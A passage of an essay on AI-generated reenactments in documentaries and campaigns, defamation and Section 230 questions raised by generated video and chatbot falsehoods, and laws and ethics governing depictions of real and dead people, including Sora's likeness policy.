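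The sentences were real evidence of what Bourdain thought, but the recording in his voice also seemed to show how he felt about them, and nobody knows how he would have read them aloud. An actor could have read them without this problem, because listeners would have known that the tone was the actor's.

Starling Lab's *After the Rubicon* (2026) compares *Roadrunner* with *The Andy Warhol Diaries*, which also used a synthetic voice to read a dead man's writing. The director of *The Andy Warhol Diaries* worked with Warhol's estate and told viewers about the voice, and the documentary was received much better than *Roadrunner*. But some viewers of *American Murder: Gabby Petito* disliked hearing a synthetic version of a murdered woman's voice read her private diary, even though the documentary disclosed it and her family had taken part.

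The dispute over Netflix's *What Jennifer Did* (2024) was about photographs of its subject, Jennifer Pan, a Canadian woman convicted over an attack that killed her mother. Viewers see pictures of her smiling and posing while a friend describes her as happy and confident. The website Futurism pointed to misshapen hands and other distortions typical of AI-generated images. Jeremy Grimaldi, an executive producer, told the *Toronto Star* that the photographs of Pan were real and that the film-makers had altered the backgrounds to protect whoever supplied them.

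Grimaldi's explanation doesn't fully account for the distortions in Pan's image, but distortions alone can't prove that the pictures were AI-generated. A cue sheet and the original files could have settled the question. A caption saying that the film-makers had altered the photographs would have helped viewers sooner. Disclosure mattered more than usual because Pan is alive, and an appeal court had ordered a new trial on the murder charge the year before the film came out.

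*Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) altered faces much more heavily and received far less criticism. David France's film follows gay and lesbian people escaping persecution in Chechnya, a republic in southern Russia. The film-makers hid these people's identities by covering their faces with those of volunteers, which kept their expressions visible, unlike blurring. Text at the beginning tells viewers about the disguises, and a slight softness around the faces keeps the disguises noticeable throughout.

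The film is almost the opposite of a generated reenactment. A camera recorded real escapes and conversations, and false faces replace the real ones, which the audience must not see. The disguise makes no claim about what anybody did. Whether an alteration makes such a claim is a better test than how much of the picture it changes, because a small change to a hand could put a weapon in it.

The Sky History series *Killer Kings* uses AI-generated material to depict historical events. According to Starling Lab, it was one of the first television series to use AI reenactments on a large scale, because traditional methods had become too expensive for a series of its scope. Starling Lab groups it with *Free Leonard Peltier*, whose directors used AI to show moments that nobody had filmed, consulted archival professionals and told viewers what they had done. Starling Lab argues that in both cases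 AI extended "what can be responsibly represented" without replacing archival evidence.

The argument is stronger for the second film, because a lack of footage is a reason to make a reenactment, while a small budget is only a reason to make it cheaply. *Killer Kings* might still be acceptable, since few viewers would mistake a generated medieval king for archive film. Its makers saved money on actors and sets, but they would still need evidence for the clothes, rooms and killings they show.

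### Two human rights campaigns

Human rights groups often have to describe abuses that the authorities did not want photographed. In 2023 Amnesty International posted generated images to mark the second anniversary of mass protests in Colombia, during which police killed and injured demonstrators. One showed officers dragging away a woman draped in the national flag. The stripes on the flag were in the wrong order, and the police uniforms were out of date.

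Amnesty had labeled the images as AI-generated. It said it wanted to protect protesters from reprisals by not publishing their real faces. Photojournalists objected that they had taken risks to photograph the same protests, and that fake pictures would make it easier to dismiss true reports of police violence. Amnesty removed the images and said it did not want the criticism to distract from the victims.

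*Exhibit A-i*, published the same year by the Australian law firm Maurice Blackburn, also used generated images to show abuse. It drew on the testimony of 32 refugees whom Australia had held in detention centres, including those on Nauru and on Manus Island in Papua New Guinea. Journalists had very little access to these centres. The project's makers turned the refugees' statements into photorealistic pictures, revised the pictures with the refugees' help, and published them alongside the testimony. The project won advertising awards, and its supporters defended it as a way to show what photographers had been kept from recording.

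Both organisations disclosed their use of AI and had a humane purpose, so neither point explains the different reactions. One difference is that real photographs existed of the protests but not of the events in *Exhibit A-i*. Amnesty could have protected people and kept the evidence by licensing photographs and blurring the faces, or disguising them as France did. Another difference is that Amnesty's woman in the flag stood for protesters in general, whereas a picture in *Exhibit A-i* depicted something that a particular person said had happened, and that person could say if the picture was wrong.

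*Exhibit A-i* is still open to criticism. Some footage of the detention centres exists, because the Kurdish-Iranian journalist Behrouz Boochani secretly filmed inside the Manus Island centre on a phone while detained there. His footage can't replace a picture of a different incident, but it could have shown viewers what the buildings looked like. Testimony also leaves gaps. A refugee may remember a guard's words exactly but not the wall behind him, yet a photorealistic picture has to include one. In the finished picture, the remembered and invented details look equally certain. Errol Morris avoided this in *The Thin Blue Line* by filming several conflicting versions of events, while *Exhibit A-i* made each account look like a photograph.

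The reaction to the two campaigns therefore seems roughly right, but the defence of *Exhibit A-i* depends on readers seeing the pictures with the testimony. A picture shared alone on social media would have much the same faults as Amnesty's.

### Which of these rules a model could apply

Three rules recur across the newsrooms, the documentary guidelines and the disputed cases. Each element of a reconstruction should be based on evidence, viewers should learn while watching that it is a reconstruction, and it should not replace real footage. None of the organisations states all three in exactly this form, and they differ on how far a film-maker may depart from them.

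Disclosure during viewing is the easiest rule for a model to apply. The model can put the word "reconstruction" in the picture itself, where a user would have to crop or edit it out, and some countries now legally require a label on generated material. It can also stop adding cues that suggest the footage is real. Jackson noticed that when a prompt gives Sora a date in the past, the clip is in sepia or black and white and looks like archive film. The BBC's guidelines call for a style that sets the reconstruction apart from real footage. A developer could change the default style for past dates without refusing any requests.

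A system could also do much of the alliance's record-keeping automatically. It already has the prompt, the software version and the date, so it could include a cue sheet with each file, and the user would only have to add where the clip appears in the film.

The rule against replacing real footage is harder to apply. A model with search could look for photographs of the Colombian protests and offer them to the user before generating any. This would often work for a famous or recent event. But a search can't find film that an archive has never digitised, so a model that finds nothing should not tell the user that nothing exists. The user may also have a good reason to want a generated scene when footage is available, such as showing a street from an angle that no camera covered.

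The rule that each element must be based on evidence is the hardest for a model to satisfy by itself. It can ask the user for sources, follow them closely and list the details it had to invent. It can also avoid some predictable errors, such as setting a night-time event in daylight. The Los Angeles Times article *TV Re-Enactment of Police Shooting Angers Officer* described that change as enough for an otherwise accurate re-creation to give viewers a false impression. But the model can't establish that the sources are honest, or interview a witness to find out what was on the wall. If a user types "police beating a protester in Bogotá" and supplies nothing else, the model can illustrate police violence, but it has no basis for a reconstruction.

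## When is a realistic depiction of a real person defamatory?

A picture is defamatory if it spreads a falsehood that damages someone's reputation. A picture of unnamed police officers beating a protester doesn't depict anyone in particular, but it may become defamatory if the user adds a real officer's name and face. The main defamation suits against AI developers so far concern text, so the closest precedents for generated video are lawsuits over television dramas.

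### What the person depicted has to prove

US defamation law differs between states, but the person suing generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, that it reached somebody else ("publication"), that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm. Many states presume harm for some accusations, such as that someone committed a serious crime. Adams (2026) noted in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware ruling about AI chatbots, that Delaware presumes harm for certain kinds of statement. Google argued that Tennessee does not, though a claimant there can rely on emotional distress without showing lost money.

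A scene can convey a factual claim without words. Courts ask what a reasonable viewer would understand the scene to claim, and whether evidence could prove that claim true or false. Calling the scene an opinion doesn't always protect its creator from liability. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a sports columnist had no special protection for suggesting that a wrestling coach lied under oath, because evidence could show whether he had.

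English law is easier on claimants than American law in two ways. Judges presume that a damaging statement is false, so the defendant must prove it true, and the claimant need not show that the defendant was careless or dishonest. But under the Defamation Act 2013 the claimant must show that the statement seriously harmed their reputation, or probably will. The UK Supreme Court decided in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) that this depends on the statement's actual effect as well as its wording, so a vicious clip that reached a dozen strangers might not qualify. A defendant who can't prove the truth may still win by showing a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest. Someone who wins in London may struggle to collect from an American company, because a 2010 federal law generally stops US courts from enforcing libel judgments made under foreign laws that protect speech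 less than American law does.

### Actual malice and material falsity

In March 1960, supporters of Martin Luther King placed an advertisement in the *New York Times* that got several details wrong. It said, for example, that police had arrested King seven times, when they had arrested him four times. L. B. Sullivan, the commissioner who oversaw the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued although the advertisement did not name him, and a jury awarded him $500,000.

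The Supreme Court overturned the award in 1964, holding in *New York Times v. Sullivan* that public officials must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The phrase is misleading, because the standard doesn't require ill will. The Court soon extended the rule to public figures such as celebrities, and explained that defendants are reckless if they had serious doubts about the statement's truth and published it anyway. Plaintiffs must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence.

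Applied literally, the actual malice rule would severely restrict docudrama, because a writer who invents a conversation knows that it did not take place. *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991) dealt with a similar problem in journalism. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over a profile by Janet Malcolm, which quoted him as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo" and saying other things that were not on her tapes. The Supreme Court held that knowingly changing a speaker's words is not actual malice unless the change materially alters their meaning. It let Masson's case continue because a jury could find that some of the quotations had done so, and in 1994 a jury found for Malcolm.

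The Court also remarked in *Masson* that readers might not take quotations as the speaker's actual words if the work is called docudrama or historical fiction. The legal question for an invented scene is therefore whether it gives viewers a materially worse impression of the person than the truth would. The lines that Morgan invented for *The Queen* pass this test because they don't make anyone look worse.

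### Four lawsuits over television dramas

The actor Olivia de Havilland sued the network FX over *Feud: Bette and Joan* (2017), a series about two rival film stars. It showed her giving an interview that never took place and calling her sister, Joan Fontaine, a "bitch". She sued for misuse of her likeness and for false light, a claim over offensive falsehoods that is closely related to defamation but distinct from it. A trial judge let the case proceed, but a California appeal court dismissed it in March 2018.

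The appeal court reasoned that viewers know such series contain invented scenes, and that the interview portrayed de Havilland favourably. She had publicly called Fontaine a "dragon lady", so the series' coarser word did not change the substance much. As a public figure, she also had to show actual malice, and the court found no sign that the makers meant to convey something damaging and false. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2019.

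Nona Gaprindashvili sued Netflix over one line in the last episode of *The Queen's Gambit* (2020), a drama about an invented American chess prodigy. A commentator at a 1968 tournament says that Gaprindashvili is the female world champion but has never faced men. By then she had played dozens of men. Netflix argued that the series was fiction and was identified as such in the credits. In January 2022 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, because viewers could take a remark about a real, named player as fact. In the novel behind the series, Gaprindashvili had often played the Russian grandmasters, so the writers had apparently reversed a statement in their own source. The parties settled in September 2022 on undisclosed terms.

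Netflix's *When They See Us* (2019) is about five Black and Latino teenagers who were wrongly convicted over the rape of a jogger in Central Park. Linda Fairstein, who ran the Manhattan prosecutors' sex crimes unit at the time, sued over scenes that showed her as responsible for coercive interrogations, the rounding up of young Black men and the withholding of evidence. In September 2023 a federal judge in New York ruled that her claims over five scenes could go to trial. He found evidence that the makers had chosen Fairstein to represent a wider injustice and, to fit that role, had given her actions and views that were not hers.

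Rosenstone's defence of invented incidents is harder to apply here because Fairstein was alive and the series used her name, whereas the quartermaster in *Glory* is an invented character. The case settled in June 2024, shortly before trial. Fairstein received no money, but Netflix agreed to give $1 million to the Innocence Project, a charity that works to free wrongly convicted people, and to move the series' disclaimer from the closing credits to the start.

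Fiona Harvey's suit over *Baby Reindeer* (2024) is ongoing. Richard Gadd based the Netflix series on his own experience of being stalked and changed the stalker's name to Martha, but viewers identified Harvey within days. In the series, Martha has two stalking convictions and a five-year prison sentence. Harvey apparently has neither, and Netflix executives eventually acknowledged that she had been subject only to a court order, according to The A.V. Club's *Netflix still trying, failing to make its Baby Reindeer lawsuit go away*.

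In September 2024, Judge Gary Klausner let the defamation claim against Netflix over *Baby Reindeer* proceed. The first episode opens with the words "This is a true story", while Gadd's earlier stage version said only that it was based on a true story. The Nightly's *Baby Reindeer* reported Klausner's view that the line encouraged viewers to take the whole story as fact, and that the character Martha behaves much worse than anything the real woman was accused of. According to The A.V. Club's *Netflix isn't getting out of its Baby Reindeer defamation suit that easy*, Netflix may have insisted on the line despite Gadd's doubts, which Klausner took as a sign of reckless disregard for the truth.

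Netflix's appeal then stalled the case for more than a year. In October 2026 the appeals court said it lacked jurisdiction. The likely reason is its October 2025 decision that defendants cannot appeal immediately when they fail to get a case thrown out early under California's law against suits that chill free speech (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025). Patton (2026) reports in *‘Baby Reindeer’ Defamation Suit Reopens After Martha Inspiration Amends Complaint* that Harvey filed a longer complaint in November 2026 and is seeking more than $150 million. The jury trial is set for May 2027, according to C21Media's *US judge sets May trial date for $150m Baby Reindeer defamation case*.

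Disclaimers made surprisingly little difference in these cases. FX won mainly because of what it had shown and because viewers understand the genre. The sentence about Gaprindashvili in *The Queen's Gambit* was still specific despite the notice in the credits. The notice in *When They See Us* did not prevent the suit, and moving it to the front probably mattered more to Fairstein's reputation than to the law, since it still doesn't identify the invented scenes. The closing credits of *Baby Reindeer* said that some characters and incidents were fictionalised, but this contradicted the opening line, which falsely claimed that the story was true. Such a claim can evidently harm a producer more than a disclaimer helps.

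### A mayor and an envelope

Suppose a builder has told a newspaper that he bribed his town's mayor for planning permission. The mayor denies it, and prosecutors have charged nobody. A user gives an image-to-video model the mayor's name and photograph, and it generates a ten-second video of her taking a thick envelope from a man in a car park.

The clip easily meets the requirement to be about an identifiable person. Taking an envelope is not a crime, but viewers who have heard the allegation will assume it holds money, and courts recognise this kind of defamation by implication. Some US courts also require evidence that the defendant intended the implication, which the prompt might supply. Sending the clip to one other person counts as publication. Many US states presume harm from an accusation of bribery, while an English court would ask who saw the clip and how they reacted.

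Falsity is harder to decide, because the bribe has been neither proved nor disproved. The car park scene is invented, but if the mayor really took the builder's money by bank transfer, a US court would probably still call the clip substantially true. If she took nothing, it is false. On a matter of public concern like this one, an American mayor generally has to prove that she took no bribe, perhaps with bank records and by attacking the builder's credibility. In England, the person who posted the clip would have to prove that she took one. Proving only that the builder had alleged the bribe would not be enough, because English law generally treats repeating an accusation as making it.

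English judges also distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate. A careful reporter would choose one of the two weaker claims. The video can't easily do this, because it shows the envelope changing hands. Davis had the same problem with the film *The Return of Martin Guerre*, which left out the "perhaps", but the mayor is alive and can sue over the omission.

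How the user presents the scene affects whether viewers take it as fact and what the user can claim to have believed.

A satirical version of the clip might show the mayor struggling to drag an envelope the size of a mattress across the car park while a brass band plays. If she sued for defamation, she would probably lose. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a magazine's parody in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken sex with his mother, because nobody could reasonably have believed it. A photorealistic clip can still be safe if the joke is visible in the picture itself. Captioning the original, believable car park scene "satire" would offer much less protection, and none where viewers received the clip without the caption.

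A labelled reconstruction might carry the words "AI reconstruction of the builder's account, which the mayor denies" throughout. The label removes the suggestion that somebody filmed the exchange, but viewers may still conclude that it happened. The label still helps the maker by disclosing the source, showing that they did not hide the denial, and making it harder to prove that they knew the accusation was false. If the builder had testified in court, a fair and accurate account of the testimony might be privileged, so the mayor could not sue over it even if the builder lied. The maker could also film the scene twice, as Morris did in *The Thin Blue Line*, and have the mayor refuse the envelope in the second version.

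In 1992 the *News of the World* printed pornographic photographs with the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* added to other people's bodies. The accompanying text explained that a computer game had used the actors' faces without their consent. The House of Lords rejected the actors' libel claim in 1995. The judges knew that many readers look only at the pictures, but held that a court must assume they read the whole article. The ruling suggests that labelling a clip prominently helps protect its publisher under English law, even if some viewers miss the label.

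The mayor's best case is against someone who posts the car park clip with no label. The user might answer that they lacked actual malice because they believed the builder, even though they knew the scene was invented. *Masson* lends some support to this argument. But realistic footage also implies that a camera caught the mayor in the act, which the builder never claimed and the user knows is false. This makes a disputed allegation look proven, and a court would probably see that as a material change in meaning.

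### The user, the platform and the developer

The user who posted the clip is the obvious defendant, but may be anonymous or have no money. In the United States, the platform that hosts it usually can't be held liable, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The law also covers users, so people who repost the clip unchanged are generally protected too. Someone who crops out the label first may not be, since the misleading version is partly their own work.

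Developers are less clearly protected, because their models produce the content. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue after ChatGPT generated a false statement that he had been imprisoned for bribery, according to Search Engine Journal. Hood had helped expose the bribery. He later dropped the matter, and most rulings on the question since then have come from American courts.

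*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first of the American suits to be decided. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit filed by a gun-rights foundation. It answered that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation, although the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Riehl soon established that this was wrong and did not publish it.

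A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She found that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what he already knew. She also found that Walters had failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. The result depended heavily on Riehl being a sceptical professional who had the real court papers.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has more convincing evidence of harm. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, contained the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. Deccan Herald reported that executives first tried Google's correction tools, without success. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), one customer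 cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive told them the summary was false. The company puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million.

Wolf River's suit against Google is probably the one that developers have most reason to fear. Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure, so it may not have to prove actual malice, which would require showing what someone at Google was thinking. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it.

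Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and they settled four months later, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. That October he sued Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault and of abusing an ex-wife who does not exist. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, so the two sides can now start gathering evidence.

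Both sides accepted for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. He must show that the particular people at Google responsible for the statements acted with it, and Adams left open who those people are when a model wrote the words. Starbuck's best evidence is that he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements appeared. If the people responsible read those letters and could have fixed the problem, their failure to act would look reckless.

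He also relies on the chatbot's supposed admissions that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" and had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. These are poor evidence, because his own case is that the chatbot makes things up. Adams let them stand only because a Delaware court at this stage considers whether an allegation is possible, not whether it is likely.

A model's answers may also mix up the people a drama depicts. The Apple TV series *Black Bird* tells how James Keene, himself a prisoner, befriended the suspected serial killer Larry Hall to get a confession. Keene alleges that AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. Hall is the one serving that sentence, so the model probably confused the two. Google argued in January 2026 that its disclaimers would keep users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026).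 That argument is awkward because Google puts these summaries above its search results. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

The mayor's video differs from all of these cases because the user supplies the accusation. Riehl and the customers of Wolf River were looking for information and got an accusation from the model. The user who asks for a video of the mayor with the envelope knows that the result is fake, so delivering the file misleads nobody. The damage starts when the user posts it. A mayor who sued the developer would therefore have to argue that the developer shares responsibility for somebody else's lie, which is a harder case than Wolf River's.

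Suppose a user asks for a clip of a mayor meeting a builder in a car park, and the model, unprompted, adds an envelope that suggests a bribe. The mayor might have trouble proving fault, because a public official must show more than carelessness. The user may have posted the clip without noticing the envelope, which is careless but not reckless, and nobody at the developer had seen it. She could lose against both of them even if the clip was false and cost her an election. A private citizen would usually need to show only negligence, for example that the developer had never tested whether its model adds signs of crime to innocent scenes. In either case, a complaint to the developer would matter, because employees who learned about the problem and did nothing could no longer say they didn't know.

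### Does Section 230 protect developers?

Section 230 covers only information from "another" provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. When ChatGPT invented an embezzlement charge, for example, no other person had written it. In *Can AI Libel You?*, the legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar in 2023 during a Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations.

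The argument for immunity is that a model rearranges other people's material, somewhat as a search engine does when it displays an extract from a page. This seems weak when the accusation appears in none of the sources, but stronger when a user requested the video. Since *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 case about a flatmate-finding website, many courts have asked whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A developer could say that the user thought of the envelope and the model only drew it, much as a word processor prints whatever libel somebody types. The mayor could reply that a typed sentence saying she took a bribe would have persuaded few people, and that the developer contributed the realism that made it believable. Both positions are reasonable, and the lawsuits over text are unlikely to settle the matter because no user in them asked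 for the falsehood.

Courts have mostly avoided the question so far. Google moved to dismiss Starbuck's suit on grounds of damages, publication and malice, and accepted for that motion that AI output can be defamatory. In *Bouck*, a case about advertisements on social media, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the ruling came at an early stage and does not bind other courts.

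Developers may also find it harder to get an early ruling from a higher court. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), a federal appeals panel dismissed Meta's immediate appeals against rulings denying it Section 230 immunity. A company in that position has to keep fighting the case or settle.

In 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for an AI Overview that wrongly linked publishing companies to a fraud. UTS (2026) explained that the warning the summary drew on was about a different business. Google relied on the protection that German and EU law gives search engines that pass on other people's material. According to PPC Land, the court rejected that defense because the summary combined several sources into an independent answer instead of just listing links. A generated video is even less like a list of links, but the court did not have to consider a user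 who had asked for the falsehood.

### What defamation law leaves out

In the United States and England, a person generally cannot be defamed after death. Nobody could sue on behalf of Elizabeth II or Margaret Thatcher over the generated clip of the Queen shouting at Thatcher, even if millions believed it. Relatives could sue only if the clip damaged their own reputations. Mountbatten's invented letter in *The Crown* could have defamed Prince Charles, who was alive, but not Mountbatten. Some places give heirs a separate right to control certain uses of a dead person's likeness. *Is This Real?*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, describes how US states are adding laws on AI impersonation.

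Defamation law also does not cover flattering falsehoods. A generated clip of the mayor carrying a child out of a flooded house could win her an election she would otherwise have lost. She has no reason to sue, and her opponent could not sue for defamation because the clip is not about him.

A fake depiction of an event usually gives no one a defamation claim if it doesn't identify anyone. The fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon could have cost investors money without defaming anyone. Members of a large group normally can't sue over a depiction of the group, either. If someone generates footage of immigrants looting a shop, an immigrant who loses customers because of it normally has no claim, since the footage isn't about any particular immigrant. Similarly, in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court held that criticism of the Montgomery police was not an accusation against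 Sullivan, the commissioner in charge of them.

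## Who should decide how a real person, living or dead, is depicted?

Defamation law does not cover flattering fakes or protect the dead, so a developer whose model can generate real people's faces has to decide whose permission it needs, if anyone's. OpenAI changed its policy several times after releasing the video model Sora 2 in September 2025, along with an app for making and sharing short clips.

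### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

At first, OpenAI's Sora 2 blocked videos of living people unless they had consented through a feature called "cameo", according to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded their faces and voices, then chose whether others could use their likeness. OpenAI let users depict historical figures even though the dead can't record a cameo. A spokesperson confirmed this policy to PCMag, Android Authority reported.

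Within three weeks, clips of King stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police had spread across social media, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes a clip in which King makes monkey noises during the "I Have a Dream" speech, and another in which John F. Kennedy jokes about the death of the activist Charlie Kirk. In one of the gentler clips, the children's presenter Fred Rogers welcomes the rapper Tupac Shakur to his neighbourhood.

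OpenAI first offered a narrow exception, saying that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask for those figures to be excluded, but it did not explain what counted as recent, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). King died in 1968. His youngest child, Bernice King, contacted the company on behalf of his estate, which manages the rights his heirs inherited. On 16 October, OpenAI and the estate announced that Sora would stop generating depictions of King while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for historical figures.

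The joint statement acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting such figures but concluded that public figures and their families should have the final say. Any estate could now ask OpenAI to exclude the person it represented. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) noted that OpenAI had not made clear how it would tell a public figure from a historical one.

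The rule for living people also had problems. The actor Bryan Cranston alerted his union to possible abuses, and OpenAI promised that performers and other individuals could decide whether Sora simulated them, according to Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025). In March 2026, OpenAI began letting users animate photographs of family and friends. Under OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users had to attest that the people pictured had consented, so the system now relied on the users' word.

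One day later, on 24 March, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and the app shut down on 26 April. OpenAI said it wanted to narrow its focus and its use of staff and computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI did not give the complaints about deepfakes as a reason, though they may have made Sora less attractive to keep.

### The right of publicity

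The King estate's request had some legal basis. Most US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control certain, mainly commercial, uses of their name, face or voice. A drinks company that prints an actor's face on its cans without permission would probably violate it. In some states the right passes to heirs, and in California it lasts for 70 years after death.

In the early 1980s, Martin Luther King Jr.'s heirs and the King Center, a nonprofit his widow had founded, sued a company that was selling plastic busts of King. Georgia's Supreme Court held in 1982 that the right of publicity survives death, even if the person never made money from it while alive.

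The right of publicity has large exceptions for news, history, biography and satire, because the US First Amendment protects them. Olivia de Havilland sued over her portrayal in the drama *Feud*, partly for violating this right. The appeal court dismissed her suit and wrote that a person portrayed in such a drama does not "own history", however famous they are.

Realism can weaken this protection. In 2013 two federal appeals courts let former college athletes pursue claims against Electronic Arts, whose video games included players with their builds and shirt numbers. The judges asked whether the company had transformed the athletes into something new, and decided that it had only shown them doing what they were known for. Oddly, under this test a faithful clip of King speaking at the Lincoln Memorial transforms him less than a clip of him robbing a shop, so the faithful clip would have to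 rely on the exception for history.

The First Amendment also limits new laws against deepfakes. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that speech does not lose protection merely because it is false. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (Munshi, 2025) cites the legal scholar Marc Blitz, who argues that deepfakes are therefore presumptively protected, though governments may still restrict some of them. But the amendment binds governments, not companies, so OpenAI could give King's heirs a veto that Congress might not be allowed to give them.

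### New laws on digital replicas

Several governments have passed or proposed laws on digital replicas, meaning realistic generated copies of a particular person's face or voice. These laws differ on whom they protect and for how long.

| Place | Status | Whom it protects | Duration after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since 2025 | Dead people with commercially valuable identities; a companion law covers living performers' contracts | 70 years |
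| New York | In force since 2021, strengthened in 2025 | Dead performers and other dead people with commercially valuable identities; older law covers the living | 40 years |
| Tennessee | In force since 2024 | Everyone, including their voices | 10 years, longer if the commercial use continues |
| US federal (NO FAKES) | Bill | Everyone | 10 years, renewable up to 70 |
| Denmark | Proposal | Everyone, with a separate right for performers | 50 years |
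| United Kingdom | No specific right; consultation promised | Nobody yet | None |

California's law on replicas of the dead comes closest to addressing reenactment. It generally requires the heirs' consent for a replica in a film or recording, but lets a documentary or biographical work portray the dead person as themselves, even with some fictionalisation. That exception doesn't apply if the work gives the false impression of being an authentic recording. A generated shot of King could therefore be lawful in a clearly presented docudrama but unlawful if posted as lost footage.

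Tennessee's ELVIS Act can make the supplier of a tool liable, but only if the tool's main purpose is to copy particular people without permission. The act probably doesn't cover a general video model. The NO FAKES bill has a similar limit, though it would also require online services to remove unauthorised replicas when someone complains. OpenAI supports the bill. In November 2026, Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass it.

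Denmark's proposal would let ordinary people object when someone publishes a realistic imitation of them, unless the imitation is satire or parody. It was still a proposal in March 2026, when the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* described it alongside a similar Dutch plan.

According to the same report, British people have little protection against replicas. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the photographer, so the person in it can't use copyright to stop a replica. A celebrity can sue a business for "passing off" goods as theirs, but must have an established reputation and show that the business misled consumers. It is unclear whether that claim would work against a replica labelled as AI-generated.

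On 30 November 2026 the performers' union Equity published a letter asking the government for "personality rights" over voice, mannerisms, movement and likeness. More than 5,000 members had signed it, including Ian McKellen and Olivia Colman, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026). The union wants the rights to cover politicians and the public as well as performers. The government had promised a consultation on replicas for the summer but now says it will begin before the end of the year, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026).

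Campaigners disagree about whether people should be able to sell the right to control how they are depicted. Some performers told the UK government that they wanted control they could never sign away, while organisations that represent them commercially often wanted the right to be transferable. If an actor can sell it outright, a studio may end up deciding how that actor appears, and the law would then protect the actor's income more than their control.

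### Can anyone wrong the dead?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist once it comes. On that view, a video made in 2025 can't harm King. The philosophers Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher argued in the 1980s that events after a death can harm the person who was once alive. King cared how people would remember him, and a racist caricature defeats that interest even though he will never learn of it.

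An event after a person's death seems able to harm them only by changing the past. Pitcher replied that if the world ended during the next presidency, it would already be true that the current president was the second to last, though the disaster would not have changed the past. In the same way, a later event can make it true that a living person's hopes were going to fail. Followers of Epicurus can accept this and still deny that a failure nobody experiences is a harm, and the dispute remains unresolved.

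People care what happens to their likeness after they die, just as they care what happens to their property, so they have reason to want others to respect their instructions. Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left a trust that restricted the use of his image until 2039. Instructions like these are better evidence of what a dead person wanted than an heir's opinion.

Relatives' distress is also real, whether or not the dead can be wronged. Kelly Carlin-McCall, daughter of the comedian George Carlin, told followers that she received daily emails about AI videos of her father and found it "overwhelming, and depressing". Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop making the videos and to stop sending them to her. A platform could help keep the videos from reaching her, for example by filtering messages, without deciding who may depict her father.

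Relatives' distress is a weaker reason for letting them decide what a depiction contains. An accurate film about a murderer may upset the murderer's children as much as a cruel joke about a comedian upsets the comedian's children, but their distress doesn't make the film less accurate. It is still a reason not to add made-up cruel details to the film.

### What an estate's veto would do

It is easy to sympathize with a veto in the King case. Bernice King wrote that many of the clips of her father "never rose to the level of free speech" and were foolishness. But the block covered every depiction of him, so it also stopped teachers from generating a clip of him marching from Selma in 1965.

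The King estate has shaped depictions of King before, through its copyright in his speeches. When Ava DuVernay made *Selma* (2014), the estate had already licensed the film rights to the speeches elsewhere, so she had to write new ones that sounded like him. In 2018 the estate's licensing company let Ram use a King sermon in a Super Bowl advertisement for trucks. Elsewhere in that sermon, King had warned about advertisers who persuade people to buy cars they can't afford. The heirs may have had good reasons for both decisions, but it is hard to argue that King would have made them himself.

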